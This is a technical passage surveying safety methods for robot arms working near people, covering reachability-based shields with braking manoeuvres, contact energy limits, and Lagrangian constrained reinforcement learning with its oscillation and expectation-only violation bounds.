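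Some researchers use the word "shield" more loosely, so the name alone doesn't tell the reader what a shield guarantees. Mulkana and colleagues use it for a barrier filter that scales down the commanded speed whenever $\tfrac{1}{2}m\|v\|^2$ would exceed an energy cap. This is a projection without a stored fallback. The shield in *CarryOn* (2026) predicts the gripper's next few positions from its recent motion and checks their distance to obstacles, ignoring surfaces the robot must touch for the task. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) stays closer to the original idea and derives both the check and the fallback from a formal model of a controller.

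### One short step with a braking plan

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a shield that stops an arm before a person can reach it. The learned policy chooses a new target position for the joints about five times a second, and the shield runs 250 times a second. It works as follows:

1. A planner computes an intended trajectory towards the policy's target.
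2. The shield takes the next 4 ms of this trajectory and appends a braking manoeuvre that follows the same path until the arm stands still.
3. It computes all the space the arm could occupy during this combined motion, and all the space the person's body could occupy in the same time.
4. If the two never overlap, the arm executes the short step, and the shield stores the new braking manoeuvre.
5. If they might overlap, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

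The third step is called reachability analysis. The exact set of reachable positions is usually impossible to compute, so the shield uses a larger set that is certain to contain it. The shield encloses each robot link and body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly test whether capsules overlap. A check took 0.5 ms on average.

Suppose an arm moves towards a hand at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The short step and the braking together take 0.104 s, during which the arm advances 27 mm. Thumm and Althoff assume that a person moves at no more than 2 m/s, so the hand could cover 0.21 m in that time. The check succeeds only if the hand is more than about 0.24 m away, plus an allowance for measurement error. At 1 m/s, the arm would need a gap of about 0.51 m.

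The guarantee follows by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose it begins a step with a verified braking manoeuvre available. If the new check succeeds, the arm executes a verified step and ends it with a new verified manoeuvre. If the check fails, the arm continues with the old manoeuvre. In both cases, it begins the next step with a verified way to stop. The arm therefore stays safe indefinitely, even though each check covers only a fraction of a second.

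The old manoeuvre is still valid even though the person has moved since the check, because the check covered every movement the person could make within the speed limit. After stopping, the arm waits until a new step passes the check.

In this version, "safe" means that the arm is standing still when anyone touches it. Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a recording of a person walking up to a table and working there. The arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. In about 10% of the shielded episodes, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the guarantee allows even though such collisions can hurt.

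### Allowing contact below an energy limit

An arm that always stops before contact cannot take a screw from someone's palm. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, therefore developed SARA shield, which keeps the same loop but allows contact if the arm is slow enough. For every robot link, body part and short time interval, at least one of these conditions must hold:

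- The link cannot touch the body part.
- They may touch, but the link cannot clamp the body part, and its kinetic energy is below the limit for free contact.
- Clamping is possible, and the link's energy is below the limit for clamping.

If even one interval fails, the whole manoeuvre fails. For link $i$, the shield computes the energy

$$T_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot q^\top E_i\, B(q)\, E_i\, \dot q,$$

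where $B(q)$ is the inertia matrix, and $E_i$ sets the speeds of all joints beyond link $i$ to zero. As with the energy barrier of Califano and colleagues, the calculation doesn't require the direction of the impact.

The shield checks whether the arm could clamp a body part against a fixed surface, such as a table, or between two of its own links. It rules out clamping against a table if the space the person can reach doesn't touch the table, or if the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the body part. The body part sizes come from measurements that cover 95% of people, so the system has to be told about anyone unusually large.

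Even with a narrow gap, an arm that is moving away from the table cannot clamp anyone against it. But every point on the link has to be moving away, because the nearest point may be rising while another swings down. For a link enclosed in a capsule of radius $r$ with end points $p_1$ and $p_2$, the lowest speed away from a surface is at least

$$n^\top \dot p_1 - \left(r + \|p_2 - p_1\|\right)\|n \times \omega\|,$$

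where $n$ is the direction away from the surface and $\omega$ is the link's angular velocity. If one end of the link rises at 0.2 m/s, and the link turns towards the table at 1 radian per second with $r + \|p_2-p_1\| = 0.4$ m, the formula gives −0.2 m/s. Part of the link may then be approaching the table, so the shield assumes that clamping is possible. The full version adds margins for errors in the measured motion and for changes during the interval.

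People can also put one hand on top of the other, so a gap too wide to clamp one hand can still clamp two. The shield therefore treats body parts that could touch as one part, with their combined thickness and the lowest of their clamping limits.

### Energy limits for blunt and sharp tools

The limits depend on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether clamping is possible. The table gives some of them in joules.

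| Body part | Blunt, clamped or free | Edge, clamped | Edge, free | Wedge, clamped | Wedge, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

For the 4 kg arm from the earlier sections, the 0.49 J limit allows a blunt tool to reach a hand at about 0.49 m/s. With an edged tool, the arm may move at 0.43 m/s if the hand is free but only at 0.1 m/s if the arm could clamp it. Recognising that a hand is free therefore lets the arm move an edged tool more than four times as fast.

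A wedge may hit a free hand with 2.0 J, while a blunt tool may use only 0.49 J, because the two limits come from different sources. The blunt limits come from the ISO standard, and Thumm and colleagues apply the same values to free and clamped contact. The limits for sharp tools on a free hand come from experiments on skin injury, so a wedge that stays below its limit may still cause pain. Those experiments used animal dew claws as a substitute for human skin.

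### How much work the arm completes

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, including stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated a shielded arm moving between two positions on the same table, and measured how far it got along its trajectory compared with an arm without a shield. The results table gives averages over the 30 recordings. The sharp tools are divided equally among edges, wedges and thin sheets.

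| Method | Blunt tool | Sharp tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Stop just before contact, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Limit speed by reflected mass | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | 82.3% |
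| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% |

Most of the improvement over the 2022 method comes from allowing slow contact at all, since SARA shield reaches 82.3% even without distinguishing free contact from clamping. The distinction adds about ten percentage points. That gain makes sense for sharp tools but is puzzling for blunt ones, whose limits are the same for free contact and clamping. Thumm and colleagues do not explain it, so the result for blunt tools deserves some caution.

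The arm stood still during the recordings, so the people had no moving robot to react to. To check whether this mattered, the researchers also ran a real arm with someone working beside it. With its tool treated as an edge, the arm completed 93.7% of the unshielded motion with SARA shield and 55.9% with the method that stops before contact. Both figures are close to those from the simulation.

### The force and pendulum tests

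To test clamping, Thumm and colleagues drove the arm into a force-measuring device that imitated the stiffness of five body parts. They used four tool shapes and measured each combination five times, for 100 measurements in total. The standard provides no force limits for sharp tools, so they calculated these from the energy limits with $F = \sqrt{2KT}$. For an edge against a clamped hand, this gives about 55 N.

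None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The researchers gave the shield the position of the imaginary body part, so the test showed how well the shield limits the impact but not whether it can locate a real person. A force sensor on the tool also made the arm react within 100 ms.

In the free-contact tests, the arm hit a pendulum. The tests used five energy limits for the shield, between 0.1 and 0.7 J, and pendulum masses from about 1.1 to 6.1 kg. The energy the pendulum received, calculated from the height of its swing, was always below the limit.

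This supports Thumm and colleagues' claim less than they suggest. The pendulum cannot receive more energy than the arm had at impact, and it may receive much less, but they write that the arm's kinetic energy cannot exceed the pendulum's. If an arm and a pendulum of equal effective mass move on together after the impact, the pendulum gets only a quarter of the arm's energy, so a reading of 0.4 J could come from an arm with 1.6 J.

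At higher speeds, the pendulum's energy was well below the limit, and the researchers suspect that the contact was not elastic. The test therefore shows that the energy passed to the pendulum stayed within the limit, but it doesn't confirm how much energy the arm had.

### Assumptions about the person and the arm

SARA shield assumes that no body part approaches the arm faster than 1.6 m/s. Thumm and Althoff used 2 m/s in 2022, and both papers cite the same safety standard. In the earlier example, lowering the assumed speed from 2 to 1.6 m/s reduces the gap required to avoid contact from about 0.24 to 0.19 m. A hand moving at 3 m/s covers 0.31 m before the arm stops, so it could reach an arm moving at 0.5 m/s even though the shield had ruled out contact.

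The shield also needs the person's position with a bounded error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-capture system, and they say that laser scanners or depth cameras would also work. For the clamping test, the shield needs a model of every surface against which the arm could trap someone. If the model omits a box, the shield could treat a contact as free even though the arm could clamp the person against the box.

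The arm must follow its planned trajectory to within a known error, because the shield enlarges the arm's reachable space by that amount. The experiments used an ordinary position controller, and the researchers cite earlier work on another controller for a proven error bound. A heavy payload or a strong push could make the error exceed the bound, and the arm might then stop later than planned or strike with more energy.

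The shield assumes that the person doesn't actively move into harmful contact, and this assumption weakens the guarantee most. The shield allows for a hand moving at 1.6 m/s when it checks whether contact is possible, but its energy calculation uses only the robot's motion. When the 4 kg arm moves at 0.49 m/s, just within the blunt limit, the spring model predicts a peak force of about 97 N on a free hand at rest. If the hand moves towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the closing speed is 2.09 m/s and the predicted force rises to about 413 N, well above the transient limit of 280 N.

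*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* explains that the ISO formula uses the relative speed of the robot and the person. Thumm and colleagues note that most methods for power and force limiting make the same assumption as theirs. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a hand moving at 1.6 m/s would experience a force of about 316 N even if it hit a stationary 4 kg arm that was free to recoil. But their claim to guarantee safety for "arbitrary human motion" is too broad, because the shield can predict where a fast-moving hand might be without limiting the force of a collision.

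### What happens after the impact

The proof covers the energy at impact but not sustained force. For that, SARA shield relies on a separate reaction scheme, such as the force sensor in the experiments. Its own braking manoeuvre brings the robot to a standstill, but clamping tests by Svarny and colleagues showed that stopping does not necessarily release a trapped hand.

Braking along the planned path can even add to the force. If the 4 kg arm touches a clamped hand at 0.2 m/s, its energy is 0.08 J, and the spring formula predicts a peak of about 110 N. But if the arm brakes at 5 m/s², its planned path continues for another 4 mm. If its motors are strong enough to follow that path, they compress the hand by 4 mm, which takes 300 N. To prevent this, the robot has to detect the contact and abandon its planned path, which the energy proof does not guarantee.

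### Shields compared with barrier filters

A barrier filter and a shield with a braking manoeuvre need different information.

| | Barrier filter | Shield with a braking manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance | A function $h$ with a permitted command at every safe state | A manoeuvre that ends in a safe state |
| Model of the robot | Dynamics that are affine in the command | Planned motion with a bounded tracking error |
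| Model of the person | Built into $h$ or added as a disturbance | Measured position and a maximum speed |
| Computed at each step | A quadratic program | All reachable positions until the arm stops |
| If the proposed command is unsafe | The nearest command that satisfies the condition | The last verified braking manoeuvre |

The quadratic program is usually small, so the hard part of building a barrier filter is finding $h$. Krasowski and colleagues note that this is especially hard when obstacles move. A shield replaces this search with computation while the robot runs. In the 30 simulated trials, SARA shield took an average of 0.41 ms per check, compared with 0.15 ms for the version that stops before contact. Both times are well within the real arm's 6 ms control cycle.

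A shield also accounts for the robot's physical limits more directly than a barrier filter does. There may be no available torque that satisfies a barrier filter's condition, but a shield has already planned how to brake within the arm's limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). If the motors can keep to those limits under the actual load, the arm always has a safe command to follow when a check fails.

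The drawback is that the shield, like the viability test of Zhang and colleagues, considers only braking and ignores swerving. Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability can compute all the states from which some escape exists, but Krasowski and colleagues report that it becomes infeasible beyond about four state dimensions. A six-joint arm has twelve, one position and one speed for each joint.

Staying on the path can also help because the arm can resume its planned motion as soon as a check succeeds. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) applies path-consistent filtering to diffusion policies, which generate motions by gradually refining random noise.

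Model predictive control combines features of both methods. It searches for the command closest to the proposed one that still leaves a safe way to continue. If it finds none, it follows the previous plan. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep its safety guarantee when obstacles move, which makes it harder to use near people.

Designers can also build the look-ahead into the barrier. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) computes a value that reflects where a learned motion will lead, and uses it in place of the distance to an obstacle. On a real arm with a fixed obstacle, this filter began to correct the motion 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, compared with about 0.1 seconds for an ordinary distance barrier, which also made the arm move less smoothly. The experiment supports the claim of smoother motion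 but does not show that the look-ahead made the arm safer, because neither filter let the arm collide.

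## How does a Lagrangian penalty teach a policy to respect a limit?

A Lagrangian penalty, unlike a filter or shield, acts during training, changing the policy so that it rarely chooses commands that break the limit. After training, nothing checks the commands unless the designer also adds a filter.

In reinforcement learning, each action earns the robot a reward, a number that is high when the task goes well. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. The algorithm is designed to maximize the expected total reward over an entire attempt, called an episode, because the effects of an action may only appear later.

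### From a force limit to a cost

To add a limit, the designer defines a second number, the cost, and a budget $d$ for it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the standard formulation, a constrained Markov decision process. With one cost, it reads

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

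Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes that the policy $\pi$ could produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A designer can turn a force limit into a cost by counting the steps in which the force is above the limit, or by summing the excess in newtons over those steps. The excess at each step is $[F - F_{\max}]_+$, where the brackets turn negative values into zero. The choice affects which contacts the policy learns to avoid. Suppose the limit is 140 N and the robot takes 100 steps per second. Counting steps gives a cost of 5 for a 150 N contact that lasts 0.05 s and a cost of 1 for a single step at 400 N, so it penalizes the mild contact five times as much as the severe one. Summing the excess gives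 costs of 50 and 260.

*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) defines the same excess for a robot that pushes a peg into a hole, but only for the force along the insertion axis. The controller enforces a permitted range for its gain at every step, so that limit always holds. The policy has to learn to limit the force, because the force depends on friction and alignment as well as on the command. He and Deng do not claim a formal guarantee that it will.

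Discounting can hide late violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 steps per second, a violation two seconds into an episode counts only 13% as much as one at the start. A robot that squeezes a hand at the end of a handover would use up little of its budget. If episodes have a fixed length, the designer can sum the cost without discounting.

### A fixed weight sets a price

For example, suppose a robot that takes screws from people's palms can approach slowly or fast. A slow handover earns a reward of 1 and never exceeds the force limit. A fast one earns 2 but exceeds the limit with probability 0.1. Each violation counts as 1 against a budget of 0.02 per handover, which allows an average of one violation in 50 handovers.

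If the robot is fast in a share $p$ of its handovers, it earns $1 + p$ on average and its expected cost is $0.1p$. The budget allows $p = 0.2$, so the best permitted policy is randomly fast 20% of the time and earns 1.2 on average.

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a fixed weight $\lambda$ from the reward for each one. A fast handover is then worth $2 - 0.1\lambda$ on average, while a slow one is still worth 1.

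| Weight | Value of a fast handover | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | Always fast |
| 9.9 | 1.01 | Always fast |
| 10 | 1 | Any mixture is equally good |
| 10.1 | 0.99 | Always slow |
| 20 | 0 | Always slow |

A fixed weight subtracts the same amount of reward for every violation, so the learner violates the limit whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes. The designer wants a violation rate of 0.02, but no fixed weight guarantees that rate. With a weight below 10, the rate is 0.1, and with a weight above 10, it is zero. At exactly 10, the 20% mixture that would give 0.02 scores the same as every other mixture.

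The right penalty weight also depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer doubles all the rewards, the critical weight rises to 20, and a weight of 15, which used to make the robot always move slowly, now makes it always move fast.

Achiam and colleagues found similar sensitivity to the penalty weight in simulation. They rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a zone narrower than the circle. With a weight of 1, the robot earned high rewards but accumulated very large penalties. With a weight of 5, it avoided penalties but never learned to earn rewards.

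### Searching for the price

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that the training process adjusts until the policy meets the budget. The reward and the weighted cost together form the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises $\mathcal{L}$ and the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ that minimises the result. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual pair of updates, which the algorithm repeats in turn:

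$$\pi \leftarrow \pi + \eta_\pi \nabla_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \big[\lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big]_+.$$

The first update improves the policy under the current penalty weight $\lambda$, with step size $\eta_\pi$. The second update raises $\lambda$ if the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below, with step size $\eta_\lambda$.

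In the handover example, suppose the learner finds the best policy for each $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ changes, and $\eta_\lambda = 10$. Training starts at $\lambda = 0$, so the robot is always fast, and each round adds $10 \times (0.1 - 0.02) = 0.8$ to the multiplier. After 13 rounds, $\lambda$ reaches 10.4 and the robot becomes slow. Each slow round subtracts 0.2 until $\lambda$ drops below 10 and the robot is fast again. From then on, training alternates between one fast round and four slow ones.

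Over a whole cycle, the robot is fast 20% of the time, which is the best permitted share, but no single policy in the cycle behaves that way. If training stops on a fast round, the final policy violates the limit five times as often as the budget allows. If it stops on a slow round, the policy is safe but earns 1 instead of 1.2. A smaller step size keeps $\lambda$ closer to 10, but the policy still switches.

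One remedy is to save the policies from the cycle and pick one at random for each handover. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that methods of this type generally need this kind of averaging to converge.

Whether training oscillates depends on the budget. With a budget of zero, the cost is never below budget, so the multiplier can never fall and the robot eventually becomes slow and stays slow. With a budget above 0.1, the robot can always be fast. *ReLOAD* (2023) makes the general point that "extreme" constraints seldom cause oscillation because either the reward or the cost dominates, while intermediate ones make training oscillate.

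*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among safe learning methods that don't use a model of the environment. *SGPC* (2026) lists common versions, such as SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag, which add a multiplier to standard learning algorithms. In the versions it analyses, one neural network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost, and the policy learns to maximise the reward estimate minus $\lambda$ times the cost estimate.

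### Why a price can be enough

Adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ may not be enough to solve the constrained problem. For any $\lambda$, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best reward a policy can earn within the limit. Even the lowest of these maxima could be higher than that reward, and the difference is called the duality gap.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that there is no gap under certain conditions. In the example, the maximum is the larger of $1 + 0.02\lambda$ for the slow policy and $2 - 0.08\lambda$ for the fast one. It is 2 at $\lambda = 0$, 1.2 at $\lambda = 10$ and 1.4 at $\lambda = 20$. The lowest value, 1.2, equals what the best permitted policy earns, so there is no gap.

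The proof works because any two policies can be blended into a third whose expected reward and cost are a weighted average of theirs, like the mixture of slow and fast. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. In the example, the best reward is $1 + 10d$ for a budget $d$ up to 0.1. Each extra 0.01 of budget raises it by 0.1, and this slope of 10 is the critical multiplier.

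The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and three further conditions matter for a robot near people.

The policy must be able to randomize between actions in any proportion. If the robot had to be either always slow or always fast, the best permitted reward would be 1, while the lowest maximum would still be 1.2, leaving a gap of 0.2. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small for a neural network that can closely approximate any policy, but they acknowledge that most networks in the literature output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network would have trouble representing a policy that moves at 0.1 m/s in four handovers out of five and at 0.4 m/s otherwise, because a single broad bell curve would often produce speeds in between.

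The theorem also requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below the budget, which is known as Slater's condition. A budget of zero can never satisfy this, because a cost that counts violations cannot be negative. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a budget of zero, the natural choice for a limit that must never be broken. The gap is still zero in the handover example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

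Finally, the robot's surroundings must follow one fixed set of probabilities. A designer may instead want the budget to hold for every contact stiffness in a range. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) reports that strong duality (a zero gap) fails for such robust problems because different policies have different worst cases.

Even when the duality gap is zero, finding the right multiplier may not produce the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. The best policy chooses between its two options at random at every step, but no fixed weighting of the rewards makes a learner settle on it.

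One solution is to keep updating the multiplier after training and make it an input to the policy. A handover robot built this way would track its violations, slow down when they exceeded the allowed average, and speed up again later. The long-run average then provably meets the constraint with probability one, but a person who meets the robot during a fast phase still faces a 10% chance of excessive force.

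### Damping the oscillation

The learner in the example jumps to the best policy for each value of $\lambda$, but a neural network changes gradually, so its swings are smoother. Suppose each update changes the share of fast handovers by $0.1 \times (1 - 0.1\lambda)$, and $\eta_\lambda$ is still 10. If training reaches $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 10$, the share swings between about 30% and 10%, and each full cycle takes about 63 updates.

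Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain such swings with control theory. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past deviations from the budget, which engineers call integral control. It reacts late, so it is still high when the cost has already come back down to the budget, and it pushes the cost too low. They add two terms:

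$$\lambda_k = \big[K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,(J_{C,k} - J_{C,k-1})_+\big]_+, \qquad \Delta_k = J_{C,k} - d.$$

$I_k$ is the running sum of the deviations $\Delta_k$, and the algorithm keeps this sum from falling below zero. The proportional term, with gain $K_P$, responds to the current deviation. The derivative term, with gain $K_D$, responds to a rising cost, even before the cost reaches the budget. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule reduces to the ordinary update.

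For the gradual learner, with $K_D = 0$ and small steps, the share of fast handovers approximately follows

$$\ddot p + 0.001\,K_P\,\dot p + 0.001\,K_I\,(p - 0.2) = 0.$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring, and the middle term is friction. Without $K_P$ there is no friction, so the swings continue indefinitely. With $K_I = 10$ and $K_P = 200$, the share falls from 30% to about 19% and then settles at 20%.

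Stooke and colleagues tested their rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur cost for touching hazards. In one task, a four-legged robot had a cost limit of 50 per episode. With the ordinary update, the cost oscillated unless $K_I$ was large, and a large $K_I$ reduced the reward. With $K_P$ at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations became indistinguishable from noise once $K_I$ exceeded $10^{-4}$, and the reward stayed relatively high as long as $K_I$ was below $10^{-1}$, a thousandfold range of workable settings. In another task, the derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the limit. The team also rescaled the cost's influence on the policy update to match that of the reward. Training was then almost identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

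Later tests found drawbacks to the PID rule. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), it removed the oscillation but led to a highly suboptimal policy. *LOCU* (2026) tried it on a task with several constraints and found relatively stable behaviour only in a narrow range of settings, around $K_I = 10^{-3}$. A robot near people may also have several constraints, such as one limit for contact force and another for the torque at each joint. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a different control rule for the multiplier and report up to 74% fewer violations. Even the largest reduction leaves about a quarter of the violations.

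### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimization, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep the policy within budget after every update. It uses data from the current policy $\pi_k$ to predict the cost of a new one, and looks for the best new policy that satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

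The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ compared with what the current policy does on average. The second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one by limiting the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. The algorithm computes its multipliers from scratch at each update.

If the handover robot is currently fast 10% of the time, its expected cost is 0.01. The algorithm raises the share until the predicted cost reaches 0.02, at 20%, and stays there. The prediction is exact in this case because each handover involves a single decision. In a longer task, a new policy also leads the robot into different states, about which the old data contain little information. Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting error is limited:

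$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state.

This bound can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it permits an excess of about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If each step above the force limit has a cost of 1, a robot that exceeds the limit at every step has a discounted cost of 100, so the bound guarantees nothing when $\epsilon$ is above about 0.07.

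*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) says that the algorithm bounds the worst-case constraint violation at each update. "Worst-case" here means the worst result an update could have. The bound applies to the expected cost, not to the force in any single handover.

The practical version solves a simpler approximation of the exact problem. If no nearby policy meets the budget, it updates the policy solely to reduce the cost. In simulated running and gathering tasks, it kept the cost close to the limit, while an ordinary multiplier often over- or undercorrected. But Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better.

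### Violations during training

A robot trained with a multiplier normally breaks the limit during training. If the multiplier starts at zero, it rises only after the robot has exceeded its budget. In the example with 13 fast rounds, a robot doing 1,000 handovers per round would commit about 1,300 violations before it first slowed down, while the budget would have allowed 260. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, which makes a long initial period of violations likely.

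A high starting value prevents many of these violations. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 in two simple tasks, the policies met the constraint but could earn much less reward. They also warn that the protection may not last, because once the multiplier has fallen, the robot may discover a behaviour that requires a higher one. Their four-legged robot roughly met its constraint until it learned to run, after about 350 updates, and then the constrained quantity spiked.

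Measurement noise causes further errors. A policy that is fast exactly 20% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 100 handovers without a violation. The measured cost is then zero, so the multiplier falls even though the policy has no budget to spare.

These violations hurt nobody in simulation, but the expected cost is then an average over simulated contacts. A policy that stays within its cost limit in training may exceed it with people if real hands are stiffer or clamped more often than the simulated ones.

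## When are violations bounded only in expectation?

If training with a Lagrange multiplier succeeds, the policy's expected cost stays within the budget. That budget limits the average over many handovers, but a person experiences each handover individually. For example, suppose two policies pick a screw from a person's palm, both with a force limit of 140 N. The mild policy exceeds the limit by 2 N in half of its handovers, and the severe policy exceeds it by 200 N in one handover out of 200. Both have a mean excess of 1 N, so training on this cost doesn't favor either one. A person could hardly tell the mild policy's 142 N from a permitted contact, but the severe policy's 340 N is above even the transient limit.

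### From an average to a probability

An average does imply something about single episodes. Markov's inequality states that for any quantity $X$ that is never negative,

$$P(X \ge x) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{x}.$$

If $X$ reaches $x$ in a share $p$ of episodes, those episodes alone add at least $px$ to the mean. With a mean excess of 1 N, an excess of 200 N or more can therefore occur in at most one handover out of 200, and the severe policy reaches this limit. An excess of 10,000 N can occur in at most one out of 10,000. The bound shrinks as the force grows but never reaches zero, so the budget does not limit the largest force. In practice, the arm's mass, top speed and motors limit it, regardless of training.

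If the cost counts violations, a budget $d$ on the expected count also limits the probability of any violation in an episode to $d$, because every episode with a violation has a count of at least one. With a budget of 0.02, at most 2% of handovers contain a violation. But such a budget would favour the severe policy, which violates the limit in only 0.5% of handovers.

Squaring the excess has the opposite effect. The mean squared excess is 2 N² for the mild policy and 200 N² for the severe one. A budget of 2 N² would rule out the severe policy and limit the chance of a 200 N excess to 2/40,000, or one in 20,000.

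Discounting weakens these bounds. In an episode of 150 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at the last step counts only $0.99^{149} \approx 0.22$. A budget of 0.01 on the discounted count then only guarantees that the chance of a violation is at most 0.01/0.22, or about 4.5%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the designer has to lower the budget to about 0.0022.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the target probability into the cost. For an episode with steps 0 to $T$ and a permitted violation probability $\delta$, each unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe step costs $-\delta/(T+1)$. The expected total must not be positive. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is then at most $\delta$, so by Markov's inequality the probability of any unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. With discounting, the bound loosens by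 an amount that vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1. In the example with 150 steps, a target of 1% gives a bound of about 2.3%. The paper also gives a stricter constant that restores the exact target.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it can reject policies that meet the target. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of one hard contact that keeps the force above the limit for five steps. Its expected number of steps over the limit is 0.05, five times a budget of 0.01, even though only 1% of its episodes contain a violation. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore constrains the probability directly and reports a better trade-off between reward and safety. However, learning algorithms must calculate how the constrained quantity changes with the policy, which is harder for a probability than for a sum of costs.

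Some cumulative constraints limit the average over steps instead of the total, which makes them much weaker. If an average of 1% of the 150 steps in a handover may be unsafe, the expected number of unsafe steps can reach 1.5, and every handover could contain a violation. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that meeting such a constraint is necessary but not sufficient for safety. It tightens the constraint by a margin that restores the intended probability of staying safe up to a chosen time horizon. In the example, to guarantee by Markov's inequality that the chance of any violation in a handover is at most 1%, the average share of unsafe steps would have to fall to 0.01/150, or about 0.007%.

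### A budget of zero

If a cost is never negative and its expected total is zero, the total is zero with probability one. A budget of zero is therefore a hard constraint, at least under the conditions the expectation averages over.

A policy that stays within the force limit in every training situation is also less affected when some of those situations become more common. Suppose the person's hand rests on a table in 1% of handovers during training but in 10% at a new workplace. If a policy breaks the limit whenever the hand is resting, and only then, its violation rate rises from 1% to 10%, while a policy that never breaks the limit with either kind of hand stays at zero. Neither policy is guaranteed to stay within the limit in a situation that never occurred in training, such as a sleeve caught in the gripper.

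The trouble is getting a learner to find such a policy. A budget of zero violates Slater's condition, so the standard proof that some finite multiplier is enough does not apply. The following example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the robot can speed up its handover a little, which earns an extra reward $s$ but causes a violation with probability $s^2$. With a penalty weight $\lambda$, the learner maximises

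$$s - \lambda s^2,$$

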